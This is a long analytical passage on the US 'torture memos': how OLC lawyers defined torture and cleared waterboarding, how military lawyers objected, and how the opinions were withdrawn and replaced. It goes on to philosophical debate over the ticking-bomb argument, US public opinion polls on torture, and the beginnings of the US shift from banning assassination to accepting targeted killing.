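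The next fallback was necessity, or the "choice of evils" defence, which allows a person to break the law to prevent a greater harm. In the textbook example, he may kill one person to save two. Bybee wrote that an attack like that of 11 September could kill thousands, so any harm to a prisoner would "pale to insignificance" beside it. The defence would be stronger the more certain officials were that the prisoner had the information needed to prevent an attack, and the likelier and larger that attack was. Philosophers call this the ticking-bomb argument. Bybee also argued that interrogators could claim self-defence when they harmed a prisoner who was attacking nobody, because he had helped to set the expected attack in motion.

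The necessity defence is not available if the legislature has already weighed the harms and forbidden the act anyway. Bybee maintained that Congress had not done so for torture, and advised that an American charged with torture could plead necessity. Yet a few pages earlier he had read the treaty's bar on emergency excuses as ruling out that plea. Israel's Supreme Court had suggested that interrogators might plead necessity, and Bybee reasoned that it could not have regarded their methods as torture, since the treaty would then have barred the defence. He used this reasoning to narrow the definition of torture. Less than three years before Bybee's advice, the United States had told the UN Committee against Torture that its law had no provision excusing torture in an emergency.

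In a letter to Gonzales the same day, Yoo gave the Office of Legal Counsel's view that the United States was bound by the convention only as modified by its own understanding, so an interrogator who complied with the statute could not breach the treaty. Yoo wrote that no nation appeared to have objected to the American definition of torture and that only Germany seemed to have commented on the US conditions, mistakenly overlooking the European objections of 1996 and the Dutch remark about the definition. He also ruled out a war-crimes case at the International Criminal Court, relying on the January advice that al-Qaeda's members had no protection under the Geneva Conventions.

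### How the lawyers cleared the waterboard

The other opinion of 1 August, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), put in writing the advice OLC had given the CIA orally on 24 and 26 July. The CIA wanted to use ten methods on Zubaydah, including grabbing his collar, slapping his face, slamming him against a flexible false wall, forcing him to hold painful positions, keeping him awake for up to eleven days and waterboarding him. It also wanted to shut him in a dark box for up to eighteen hours, or in a smaller one for up to two. Because he seemed afraid of insects, it proposed putting a harmless one, such as a caterpillar, in the box with him.

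In waterboarding, interrogators strap the prisoner to a sloping bench with his feet raised and lay a cloth over his face. They pour water onto the cloth for 20 to 40 seconds, which restricts his breathing and makes him feel that he is drowning. They then lift the cloth, let him take three or four breaths, and may repeat the process for up to about 20 minutes in one session. The CIA told the lawyers that the prisoner cannot control the sensation even if he knows he is not drowning.

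The lawyers first concluded that the waterboard caused no physical pain. Because they treated "pain or suffering" as a single idea, they reasoned that a painless method could not cause severe suffering either. They added that even if a court separated the two, the waterboard would not cause severe suffering, because it was "simply a controlled acute episode" and suffering implied something longer.

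The lawyers then considered whether waterboarding caused mental pain through any of the four causes listed in the statute. They concluded that it "constitutes a threat of imminent death", which was one of the four, because any reasonable person on the bench would feel that he was drowning and would not know about the doctors and precautions. But the statute also requires prolonged mental harm, which the CIA did not expect because the prisoner felt relief almost as soon as the cloth came off. The lawyers therefore concluded that waterboarding did not cause severe mental pain and, without severe pain, was not torture.

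The lawyers also gave the interrogators a defence based on intent. The CIA had consulted psychologists, reviewed studies and drawn up a profile of Zubaydah that described him as resilient. The lawyers treated this research as evidence that the interrogators honestly believed they would cause no lasting harm. They reasoned that an interrogator with this belief could not have the specific intent to cause such harm, even if it occurred.

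The evidence that no harm would follow came largely from SERE, the programme in which the American military uses harsh methods on its own personnel to prepare them for capture. The Office of Legal Counsel cited figures for 26,829 Air Force trainees between 1992 and 2001, of whom instructors withdrew only 0.14 per cent for psychological reasons. But the official who supplied the figures had no experience of using the waterboard, and the Air Force did not survey its trainees afterwards. The case for the waterboard itself rested mainly on oral reports from Navy training. In any event, a trainee, unlike a prisoner in a secret jail, knows that his own side is running the exercise and that it will end soon.

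The reasoning could also permit acts that Bybee's general opinion gave as examples of a threat of imminent death, such as mock executions and Russian roulette. An interrogator could fire an empty pistol at a prisoner's head without committing torture, provided he honestly believed that the man would recover within a few months. The Senate is partly to blame because it wrote "prolonged mental harm" into the American understanding in 1990, and OLC later used that phrase to authorize interrogation methods.

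The lawyers limited their approval to the facts the CIA had given them, including the agency's assurance that it would not use the methods with substantial repetition. In August 2002 interrogators used the waterboard on Zubaydah at least 83 times, according to the CIA's inspector general. The CIA had also told OLC that he was the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda and that the interrogation team was certain he was withholding information. The Senate intelligence committee later found that the team had not been certain, and that the CIA itself eventually concluded he had not been a member of al-Qaeda.

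### The military's lawyers object

The Pentagon was separately pursuing harsher interrogation. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved stress positions, forced nudity and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the American base in Cuba. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, warned that such treatment could amount to torture and threatened to put his objections in writing. Rumsfeld withdrew the approval in January 2003 and set up a working group to study the question.

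Yoo supplied the group's legal framework and put it into a formal opinion for the military on 14 March 2003. He repeated most of the August reasoning and extended it. He argued that ordinary federal laws against crimes such as assault and maiming did not apply to interrogations of enemy fighters when the president had authorised them. The group's draft of 6 March, which Scoop's *Full Text* reproduces, set out international law "as interpreted by the United States".

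The senior uniformed lawyers of the armed services objected in writing. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force warned in February 2003 that several of the more extreme methods were on their face crimes under American law, including military law, and that interrogators and their commanders risked prosecution. He also thought the methods would damage the forces' discipline and self-image. Rear Admiral Michael Lohr of the Navy asked whether the public would accept practices that might be technically legal but went against the country's basic values. The lawyers could not overrule OLC, but in April 2003 Rumsfeld approved a shorter list of 24 methods that left out the waterboard. Their protests therefore probably had some effect on the military, though they had none on the CIA.

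These men fit Kutz's account of professionals who hold a norm most firmly because they learned it in training. Rives and Lohr appealed to values, but they also warned of harms such as prosecutions, lost support abroad and reprisals against captured Americans. Once OLC had opened torture to debate, its opponents also had to weigh advantages and disadvantages.

### Leak, withdrawal and replacement

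Goldsmith read the opinions soon after he took charge of OLC and thought they were badly reasoned and far broader than the questions required. In December 2003 he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's March opinion. The August opinion on the general standard remained in effect until it became public. In the spring of 2004 CBS News broadcast photographs of Americans abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and in June *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* reported on the legal advice.

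Most of the lawyers who commented harshly criticised the opinion. The Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, collected their reactions in its *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009). Harold Koh, the dean of Yale Law School, called the opinion "blatantly wrong", and Cass Sunstein of the University of Chicago called it "egregiously bad". The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied that Bybee had done a lawyer's job by analysing the law and leaving morality and policy to others. On 22 June Gonzales told reporters that some of the discussion was "irrelevant and unnecessary" to anything the president had decided. The department withdrew the opinion that month, and Goldsmith resigned.

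His acting successor, Daniel Levin, signed the replacement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), on 30 December 2004, and OLC published it the same day. Levin opened by calling torture abhorrent to American law and values. He rejected the organ-failure test, explaining that the health statutes do not define severe pain. He noted that critics had thought the Reagan administration's proposed threshold of "excruciating and agonizing" pain too high, and that the wording was never adopted. He also accepted that physical suffering could be torture without severe pain, and that mental harm need not last for months or years.

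Levin declined to settle what "specifically intended" meant and wrote that officials should not rely on fine distinctions about its meaning to approve doubtful methods. He added that the statute has no exception for torture done for a "good reason", such as national security. He dropped the sections on the president's powers, necessity and self-defence as unnecessary but did not reject their arguments, so a later administration could revive them.

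The new definition changed little in practice. Levin wrote in a footnote that he had reviewed OLC's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that "any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standard. OLC therefore still regarded the methods it had approved for Zubaydah under the organ-failure test as lawful, even after it dropped that test. Levin's definition also required physical suffering to be lasting or persistent as well as intense, which left room for waterboarding in 40-second bursts.

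### Why the programme continued

The CIA kept its permission after Goldsmith withdrew the general opinion, because that permission rested on the separate opinion about Zubaydah, which he left in place. While Levin worked on the replacement, the Justice Department approved the use of specific methods on individual prisoners.

In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, by then OLC's senior lawyer, replaced the Zubaydah opinion with two new ones, which the Office of Professional Responsibility summarises. In one, Bradbury did not use Bybee's organ-failure test but still found that the individual methods would not violate the torture statute. In the other, he found that combining them would not make a prisoner unusually susceptible to severe pain or suffering. James Comey, the Deputy Attorney General, opposed the opinion on combined methods and told colleagues that they would be ashamed when the world learned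 of it. Gonzales, who had become Attorney General, let it stand.

On 30 May 2005 Bradbury signed a third opinion, on Article 16 of the Convention against Torture, which covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. He advised that the article did not apply to the CIA's prisons abroad, and that the agency's interrogation methods would comply with it even if it did. The American reservation of 1994 supported this advice because it limited such treatment to what the US Constitution forbids. In early 2006 Philip Zelikow, an adviser to the Secretary of State, wrote a memorandum disputing Bradbury's reading. By Zelikow's account, the White House tried to collect and destroy every copy.

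Chafetz and Pozen's idea of decomposition describes these years well. OLC gave up the arguments that had embarrassed the government, kept its conclusions and presented each new opinion as a more careful way of complying with the ban. Bradbury's opinions helped the programme more than Bybee's had because they rested on a definition of torture that critics found much harder to attack. Congress further protected US officials with the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which Schmidt and Sikkink describe as retroactive immunity for torture.

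Schmidt and Sikkink date the CIA's secret detention programme from late 2001 to early 2009 and find that torture and cruelty continued until late 2007. The Senate intelligence committee, which studied millions of pages of CIA records and published its findings in December 2014, counted at least 119 detainees. The CIA used what the government called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them, in at least 17 cases without authorisation from its headquarters. By the CIA's own criteria, at least 26 detainees should never have been held. The committee also found that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information. The agency and the committee still disagree about whether the methods produced useful intelligence.

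### The ethics inquiry and Yoo's defence

The Justice Department's ethics office began a full investigation in October 2004. Investigators learned that most of Yoo's emails had been deleted and could not be recovered. Their final report, dated 29 July 2009, found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by failing to give independent, thorough and candid advice, and that Bybee had shown "reckless disregard" for the same duty (JURIST, *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations*, 2010). The office planned to refer both men to their state bars. They could have lost their licences (Mother Jones, *OPR*, 2010).

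David Margolis, the career official who had handled such appeals since the 1990s, overruled the finding on 5 January 2010. Under the ethics office's own rules, a lawyer commits professional misconduct only if he breaks a known and unambiguous standard, and Margolis was not persuaded that the investigators had identified one. They had left those rules out of their first two drafts. They had also changed their criticism of the health-benefits argument. In the second draft they wrote that they knew of no authority for comparing phrases in unrelated statutes, but in the final report they accepted the technique and objected that the health statutes were nothing like the torture statute.

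Margolis wrote that his decision did not endorse the legal work. He found that both men had shown poor judgment, and he feared that Yoo's sincere but extreme views of presidential power had clouded his sense of duty to his client. Mother Jones reports that he thought it a "close question" whether Yoo had knowingly or recklessly given bad advice. His ruling therefore settles whether the department could discipline the two lawyers, but it does not affect Levin's objections to their reasoning.

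In his reply to the investigators, Yoo accused them of ignoring their own requirement of a guilty state of mind, then adding it afterwards to save a conclusion they had already reached. Elsewhere he has argued that his job was to interpret an untested law and that choosing the methods was up to policymakers. No court had interpreted the torture statute, as OLC had warned the CIA at the time. Michael Mukasey, Bush's last Attorney General, and his deputy also complained that the investigators had ignored how little time the lawyers had and how frightened the country was. Haste may explain some of the errors of August 2002, but not why Yoo repeated the main arguments for the military seven months later.

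Yoo's strongest argument is that Levin replaced the opinion for appearances' sake and that nothing changed for the interrogators. Levin's footnote supports him. His argument is a poor defence of the organ-failure test, but it is a fair criticism of the officials who disowned the test and kept the methods. Neither Yoo nor Bybee lost his position over the opinions. By the time of Margolis's decision, Yoo was teaching law at Berkeley and Bybee was a federal appeals court judge.

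## The ticking-bomb argument and public support for torture

In 2002 Jay Bybee advised the White House that an interrogator might plead necessity. He had in mind a prisoner who could stop an attack by talking. Lawyers and philosophers had argued about such a prisoner for decades. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* describes how, before 2001, the constitutional scholar Charles Black had used the example of an atom bomb ticking somewhere in a city. After the September 11 attacks, politicians used the example too. Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator, rejected the idea that torture should never be used and argued that most senators would back it to find a ticking bomb.

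### What the argument assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* gives a full version. Terrorists have hidden a small nuclear device in London, and the police have caught their leader, who refuses to talk. Intercepted calls show that the attack is under way, and there is no time to evacuate the city. The argument for torturing him runs as follows:

1. A bomb will soon kill many innocent people.
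2. The captive knows where it is.
3. Torture will make him reveal the place in time for the police to disarm it.
4. Nothing else will prevent the explosion.
5. Officials may torture a guilty person when only that will save many innocent people.
6. Therefore, officials may torture the captive.

Apart from the moral claim in the fifth line, the premises are claims of fact, and in a thought experiment they are true by stipulation. A real interrogator has to find out whether they are true before the bomb goes off. For this reason David Luban, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, calls the argument a form of "intellectual fraud" in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). He discusses a case that defenders of torture cite as a real ticking bomb. In 1995 police in the Philippines, who had heard of possible threats to the Pope, tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks and broke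 most of his ribs. He revealed an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners. The police were surprised that he survived. They had not known of the plot when they began, and they would have tortured a man who knew nothing in the same way.

An official who only counts lives could justify torture even when it is doubtful that the captive knows anything useful. A one per cent chance of saving a thousand people is worth ten lives on average, so the official could torture nine people to get that chance. If one of fifty prisoners knows where a terrorist leader is hiding, the same official has a reason to torture all fifty. Luban adds that if numbers are all that matter, the official could also torture a suspect's child in front of him.

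The ticking-bomb argument works only if there is enough time for torture to succeed but too little for any other method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if an attack is only moments away, there is no time to torture anyone, and if it is further off, the police can try other methods, such as intercepting the other plotters' messages. Even if the timing fits, the captive may lie or hold out, although the police can check a location the captive gives by going there.

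Police have faced cases close to the ticking-bomb scenario, so the political theorist Mayerfeld goes slightly too far in concluding that such cases do not occur and that their features make them almost impossible. A former Australian police officer described how colleagues beat a car thief until he said where he had left the stolen car, which had a small child inside in extreme heat. In the American case of *Leon v. Wainwright*, officers choked a kidnapper and twisted his arm until he revealed where his partner was holding the victim, and in 1984 a federal appeals court accepted this as reasonable. In both cases the police knew that a particular person was in danger and had good reason to think they had the right man. German police thought the same in 2002 when they threatened to torture a kidnapper, but the boy they hoped to save was already dead.

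People who accept all the argument's facts still disagree about its moral premise. In 1949 Mr Cocks, a British delegate to the talks on the European Convention on Human Rights, proposed a declaration that society should rather perish than permit torture. His colleagues applauded but left the declaration out of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such absolutism is hard to defend, because most people accept killing in self-defence, and killing someone can be worse than torturing him. Absolutists can answer that an attacker killed in self-defence is still fighting, whereas a prisoner strapped to a bench is helpless. Luban adds that a torturer sets out to break another person's will, which he considers a small-scale tyranny.

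### Dirty hands and torture warrants

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, took a middle position in a 1973 essay on what he called the problem of dirty hands. *Torture and Ticking Bombs* (Hall, 2022) retells his example, in which aides ask a newly elected politician to authorise the torture of a rebel leader who knows where bombs are hidden around the city. Walzer thinks the politician should agree, while still believing, in a phrase Hall quotes, that torture is "wrong, indeed abominable, not just sometimes, but always". The politician does what the city needs but is guilty of a serious wrong, and the prohibition keeps its force because he knows he has broken it. The OLC opinions, by contrast, told interrogators in advance that they would be doing nothing illegal.

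Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, wanted any decision to use torture made openly. Two months after the attacks, he asked in the Los Angeles Times (2001) whether a judge could issue a "torture warrant" allowing the FBI to use non-lethal force on a suspect. In *The Torture Warrant* (2004), he explains that he opposes torture in general and wants less of it. His proposal rests on a prediction that any government facing an imminent mass attack would use torture and that the public would approve. If so, he thinks it better for an accountable official to approve each use and keep a record. In *Warming Up to Torture*, he suggests that a judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and review the case thoroughly afterwards.

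Dershowitz had in mind the alternative that two prominent civil libertarians admitted to favoring when they debated him. They would want non-lethal torture used to save thousands of people, but without official recognition. The lawyer Floyd Abrams said that a democracy sometimes has to act "off the books and below the radar screen". Dershowitz replies that citizens cannot judge what they do not know about. He cites General Paul Aussaresses, who supervised torture for the French army in Algeria and later wrote a book about it. French prosecutors charged him for justifying the torture, not for what he had done to Algerians.

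Judge Richard Posner defended the unofficial exception. He thought that officials would explore the outer limits of any rule permitting torture, so it was better to leave the ban in place and not enforce it in extreme circumstances. Dershowitz objects that "extreme circumstances" can expand without end. He also cites two cases as evidence that warrants restrain officials. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration could tap Martin Luther King's telephones without asking a judge. In August 2001 government lawyers did not seek a national security warrant against Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had aroused suspicion, because they expected a judge to refuse.

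Both examples concern surveillance, where judges could draw on a long tradition of protecting privacy. The closest American equivalent to advance approval of torture came in August 2002, when lawyers reviewed the CIA's ten proposed methods and cleared them all. Dershowitz could fairly say that he did not propose secret advice from the executive's own lawyers. Still, the episode shows how readily reviewers can approve what the government wants when they share its fears and hear only its account of the facts.

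### From one case to an institution

Many critics would accept torture in the single London case but object to moving from there to a standing arrangement for it. Henry Shue, whose 1978 article "Torture" shaped the modern debate, warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". He later argued that the ticking-bomb story idealises the facts by assuming that the right man has been caught and will answer promptly and truthfully. He added that it also leaves out the organisation needed to torture competently.

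Luban writes that interrogators need training to overcome their revulsion, which requires teachers and a body of technique, and that doctors are needed to keep prisoners alive. Governments may also want research into better methods. In the ticking-bomb argument, one reluctant official weighs the decision and carries out the torture, but in a real agency a senior official decides and someone else carries it out. Senior officials also tend to avoid knowing the details. At Abu Ghraib, intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner "has a bad night" and left them to work out how.

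Routine torture also changes the people who carry it out. In Argentina's campaign against left-wing guerrillas in the 1970s, many torturers had qualms until priests reassured them. By the end, young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, is more concerned about the law itself. In *Torture and Positive Law* he calls the ban on torture an "archetype", a rule that stands for the wider commitment to separate law from brutality. On that view, a legal exception would also damage other limits on police and jailers, because people understand those limits partly through the ban. Luban (2008) argues in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* that the ticking-bomb story does similar damage to ordinary moral thinking, because it turns a moral choice into a brain-teaser and so wears away the boundary between what people will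 and will not consider. This is the loss of the filter that Kutz describes, and it could begin with a lecture or a television discussion.

A person can consistently accept torture in a single case and reject it as an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with sailors who, adrift without food, killed and ate their cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder and the authorities commuted the sentence, but nobody proposed legalising such killings. Laws have to cover many situations and many officials, so a rule can be right even if a rare act that breaks it is also right. An institution is also hard to remove once it has staff, procedures and a purpose. According to Mayerfeld, Jeff McMahan thinks torture is permissible in a few cases but supports an absolute legal ban, because governments cannot authorise it for those cases without causing wider use.

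Dershowitz answers that torture will happen anyway and that warrants would reduce it. He concedes that this is a factual claim and says he would reconsider if warrants turned out to encourage torture.

### Israel's regulated exception

Israel tried something close to an official exception. In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, examined the General Security Service, which questioned Palestinians suspected of terrorism. It found that interrogators had used force for years and lied about it in court. The commission condemned the lying but accepted that interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" to prevent attacks, relying on the defence of necessity. It put the detailed limits in a secret annex.

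Ten years later the methods included violent shaking, painful restraint, hooding, loud music and long periods without sleep. In 1997 the UN Committee against Torture concluded that they amounted to torture, especially in combination. Israel's delegation denied this and told the committee that such interrogations had helped to prevent some 90 attacks in two years and, in one recent case, to locate a bomb. The bomb case comes close to the philosophers' example. But Luban reports that interrogators were by then torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives, more than any plausible number of ticking bombs could explain.

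On 6 September 1999 the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, ruled that the security service had no authority to use these methods. The judges acknowledged the danger, noting that attacks had killed 121 people in Israel between January 1996 and May 1998. Chief Justice Aharon Barak wrote that a democracy must often fight "with one hand tied behind its back". The court also held that the necessity defence could not authorise such methods beforehand, though an interrogator might still plead it if prosecuted. The resulting law resembles Walzer's position that the act is forbidden and a person who commits it in an emergency has to explain himself afterwards.

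Dershowitz regards the ruling as proof that openness works, because the judges could confront the practice only after the Landau Commission had described it. Luban thinks the court retreated from its earlier tolerance because the interrogators were out of control. He is inferring the judges' motive, since the legal ground was a lack of authority, but his figure weakens the case for expecting an exception to stay small. Openness did help to end the practice, though only after twelve years, in a case that dated from 1994. Israel did not test exactly what Dershowitz proposes, because judges had not approved each interrogation. It did test whether written limits and official supervision could confine torture to emergencies, and they failed to do so.

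### Whether the CIA faced a ticking bomb

The CIA's handling of Abu Zubaydah fits the argument badly. The Senate intelligence committee found that interrogators left him in isolation for 47 days without asking him a question, between the agency's request for legal advice in April 2002 and its first use of the waterboard that August. Officials who believed that a bomb was about to explode would hardly have done this. The interrogators were also less sure of what he knew than the CIA told the lawyers. They had no particular bomb to find and wanted information about al-Qaeda in general, which Luban calls a "fishing expedition". If al-Qaeda itself counted as the bomb, the argument would justify torture to get any intelligence that helps to defeat an enemy.

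The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report examined the twenty counterterrorism successes that the CIA most often credited to its harsh methods, and found every claim wrong in some fundamental respect. Some of the successes were unrelated to what tortured prisoners said. In other cases, the prisoners only repeated what the agency had learned elsewhere. The CIA's best-known claim concerned the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden. The committee found that the most accurate detainee information about him came from Hassan Ghul, who provided it before the agency used the harsh methods on him.

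In its written reply, the CIA conceded that some of its statements had been inaccurate but defended the programme's results. It maintained that prisoners subjected to the methods had supplied intelligence that helped to stop attacks, capture terrorists and save lives, and that they had helped analysts to see the courier's importance. One weakness of the committee's investigation was that its staff worked from documents and interviewed none of the officers involved. Republican members of the committee also rejected the findings.

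The two sides disagree about less than it seems. The CIA took no position on whether it could have got the same information by other means, and called the answer unknowable. The ticking-bomb argument requires that nothing else will work, so the CIA's own defence leaves that premise unproved. Intelligence can also be useful without meeting the argument's other conditions, such as urgency. Ghul talked in 2004, seven years before American forces killed bin Laden.

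### What Americans thought

In *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, Gronke, Rejali and colleagues collected 32 polls covering about 30,000 people. On average 55 per cent opposed torture and 41 per cent favoured it, and no poll before June 2009 showed a majority in favour. Most questions presented torture as a way of getting information about terrorism, so respondents did not oppose it merely because they thought it useless. These results contradict the common assumption among journalists and politicians during the Bush years that most Americans would accept torture if it prevented an attack.

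The most consistent polling series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked whether torturing suspected terrorists "to gain important information" could often, sometimes, rarely or never be justified.

| Date of Pew poll | Often or sometimes (%) | Rarely or never (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 43 | 53 |
| March 2005 | 45 | 52 |
| October 2005 | 46 | 49 |
| October 2006 | 46 | 51 |
| January 2007 | 43 | 54 |
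| November 2007 | 48 | 48 |
| February 2008 | 48 | 50 |
| February 2009 | 44 | 51 |
| April 2009 | 49 | 47 |
| November 2009 | 54 | 41 |

These figures fit poorly with McKeown's claim that Americans came to accept torture widely after 2001. Opinion barely moved while Bush was president. But Gronke and colleagues exaggerate when they write of "strong majorities" against torture, because Pew's respondents split almost evenly.

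Much of the disagreement about public support for torture comes from how writers classify the same answers. The Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009) reports that in April 2009, 15 per cent said torture was "often" justified, 34 per cent "sometimes", 22 per cent "rarely" and 25 per cent "never". Gronke and colleagues count "rarely" as opposition, as Pew's own director did, yet someone who thinks torture is rarely justified has accepted an exception to a ban that allows none. The country was divided over whether to use torture, but 71 per cent rejected an absolute ban. Similarly, Luban cites a November 2001 poll in which 32 per cent favoured torture as a sign that American abhorrence had shallow roots, while Gronke and colleagues record the same poll as 66 per cent opposed.

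McKeown also relied on the public's apathy, which is different from approval. A person may dislike torture and still not vote or march against it. The data rule out a steady conversion of the public between 2001 and 2008, but they cannot rule out a sudden change in September 2001, because the earliest poll in the collection dates from that October. Schmidt and Sikkink cite both McKeown and Gronke and colleagues for a shift towards torture, but Gronke and colleagues support that claim only for the end of the period.

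Support rose in 2009, after President Obama had banned the methods and former Vice President Dick Cheney had begun to defend them in public. Gronke and colleagues suspect that supporting torture became a way to show party loyalty, as supporting the death penalty had. If they are right, McKeown was right about how officials change opinion, but the change came after those officials had left office and were arguing openly. The timing fits a reaction to Obama just as well, and the polls cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

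Support remained at the higher level for some years. *(Un)Accountability for Torture*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that Pew found 53 per cent support in December 2011. Days after the Senate report appeared in December 2014, Pew asked about the CIA's methods after 11 September. It found that 51 per cent considered them justified, 29 per cent did not, and 56 per cent believed they had helped to prevent attacks. When Pew asked in late 2016 whether torture was ever acceptable, 48 per cent said it was in some circumstances and 49 per cent said it never was. These questions differ too much from the earlier ones to show a trend, but the results suggest that the Senate committee's findings did not turn the public against the programme.

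### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can change poll results on torture more than several years of events did. Between August and October 2006, reported support among Americans tripled without a matching change in opinion. In August a *Time* poll found 15 per cent in favour of allowing torture of suspected terrorists to prevent attacks. In September 35 per cent told CBS News and *The New York Times* that torture was sometimes justified, and in October Pew's four-part question produced 46 per cent.

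Support also depends on whether a poll names the method. In a 2009 Gallup poll, 55 per cent approved of "harsh interrogation techniques", with no method specified. In 2004, about 80 per cent opposed holding a prisoner's head under water, while about two-thirds accepted depriving him of sleep. The government's preferred phrase therefore probably gained it some support, though many people who rejected torture by name accepted some of the milder methods on the CIA's list.

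In polls in 2004 and 2009, the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), a research group, varied how likely a prisoner was to have information and whether it concerned a possible attack or only a suspected member of a terrorist group. Gronke and colleagues report the results for the most alarming version, in which there was a strong chance that the prisoner had information that could stop an attack. In 2004, 81 per cent opposed electric shocks in this case, and 81 per cent opposed holding the prisoner's head under water. An ABC News and *Washington Post* poll that year described no plot and found 82 and 78 per cent opposed, respectively. The comparison is rough because different organisations ran the polls, but it gives no sign that an explicit threat makes people accept the harshest methods.

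American troops in Iraq were somewhat more accepting of torture when the stakes were higher. In a 2006 survey, 39 per cent of Marines and 36 per cent of soldiers thought torture justified to gather information. When the purpose was to save a comrade's life, the figures rose to 44 and 41 per cent. The majority's opposition fits Kutz's view of military professionals, though it also reflects the harm torture does to the people who have to carry it out.

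Television seems to persuade by showing torture succeed. In a later experiment, Erin Kearns and Joseph Young showed participants scenes from *24*, an American drama in which agents race to stop terrorist attacks and often torture suspects. People who watched torture work became more supportive of it. Such experiments measure opinion soon after viewing, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts. Many Americans already believed that the real programme had worked. A Fox News poll from January 2009, reported by Common Dreams (2009), found that 45 per cent thought harsh interrogation had saved American lives since 2001 and 41 per cent did not.

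Supporters of torture also overestimated how many people agreed with them. In 2008, Gronke and colleagues asked 1,000 people for their own view of torture and what they thought the average American's was. The 30 per cent who said torture was "sometimes" justified believed that 62 per cent of the country would give the same answer. The 29 per cent who answered "never" estimated public opinion most accurately. No comparable survey of officials exists. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, did say in 2014 that "we thought we were doing the nation's will", although the polls of the time gave him little reason to think so.

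## From banned assassination to accepted targeted killing

Government lawyers cleared the CIA's interrogation methods by narrowing the meaning of torture. A government can also leave the definition of a banned act unchanged and classify its own conduct as something else, as the United States did with killing. It has formally banned assassination since 1976, yet after 2001 presidents of both parties ordered the deaths of suspected terrorists far from any battlefield. Officials came to call this targeted killing, meaning a state's planned killing of a named or selected person who is not in its custody.

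### An undefined ban

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church examined alleged American plots to kill foreign leaders and rejected assassination as an instrument of policy. President Gerald Ford responded in February 1976 with an executive order that forbade government employees to engage in "political assassination". Jimmy Carter's 1978 order dropped the word "political", and Ronald Reagan kept Carter's wording in Executive Order 12333, which he issued in 1981 and which remains in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (2002) notes that none of the three orders defined "assassination".

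The ban can be read broadly, as covering any killing of a chosen individual for political purposes, or narrowly, as protecting only foreign officials, whose deaths the Church committee had investigated. Ford's message to Congress supports the narrow reading, because the law he offered to back would have made it a crime to assassinate "a foreign official in peacetime". The longer history also supports it, since a rule that developed to protect rulers does not clearly protect a guerrilla leader. Ward Thomas argues in *Norms and Security* that great powers prohibited political assassination because the rule strengthened their position against other states and non-state groups.

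W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, worked out the argument that later administrations would use. In the US Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), he treated assassination as a kind of murder, which is unlawful by definition, so a lawful killing could not be assassination. He wrote that a killing in peacetime could be lawful self-defence against an actual attack, an imminent attack or a "continuing threat", and he put terrorist leaders in the last category. Lawyers at the CIA and at the State, Defense and Justice Departments agreed with the memorandum, though it was not a statement of policy.

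On this reasoning, the executive order forbids only killings that other law already forbids. In January 2001 a member of the House introduced a bill to repeal the order, but repeal was unnecessary because the president's lawyers could give him the same freedom by concluding that a killing was lawful.

### Criticism of Israel and a strike in Yemen

The American government did not extend this tolerance to Israel, which was killing Palestinian militants during the uprising that began in 2000. "We think this policy is not right," State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said in July 2001 (Al Bawaba, *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel*, 2001). At the end of that month, an Israeli missile killed two members of Hamas and two young boys. The next day, Secretary of State Colin Powell called such responses "too aggressive" (MERIP, *Israel, the US and Targeted Killings*, 2003).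 On 27 August, after Israel killed the leader of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, the State Department (2001) said, "We remain opposed to targeted killings."

Boucher objected that day on practical grounds, saying the killings inflamed a volatile situation and made calm harder to restore. He accepted that Israel had a right to defend itself and did not call the killings illegal. The United States could therefore later kill its own enemies without contradicting an earlier legal position, though it looked inconsistent. JTA's *U.S. Govt. called hypocritical for blasting Israel's war on terror* reports that in October 2001 Jewish members of Congress accused the administration of hypocrisy because it still criticised Israel after the attacks on New York and Washington.

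On 3 November 2002, a missile from a CIA drone destroyed a car on a remote road in Yemen, killing six men. One was Qaed Senyan al-Harethi, whom American officials linked to the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. The US government did not formally admit responsibility, but Crimes of War (2002) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, praised "a very successful tactical operation" on CNN.

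Reporters asked Boucher how the strike differed from Israel's targeted killings. VOA's *US Defends Alleged Attack in Yemen, Remains Opposed to Targeted Killings* (2002) quotes his answer: "I'm not drawing a distinction between anything and anything else." He added that the American objections had been "particular to that set of circumstances", meaning the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, spoke of "a different kind of war with a different kind of battlefield". Anna Lindh, the Swedish foreign minister, said the strike was a "summary execution" if the United States had carried it out.

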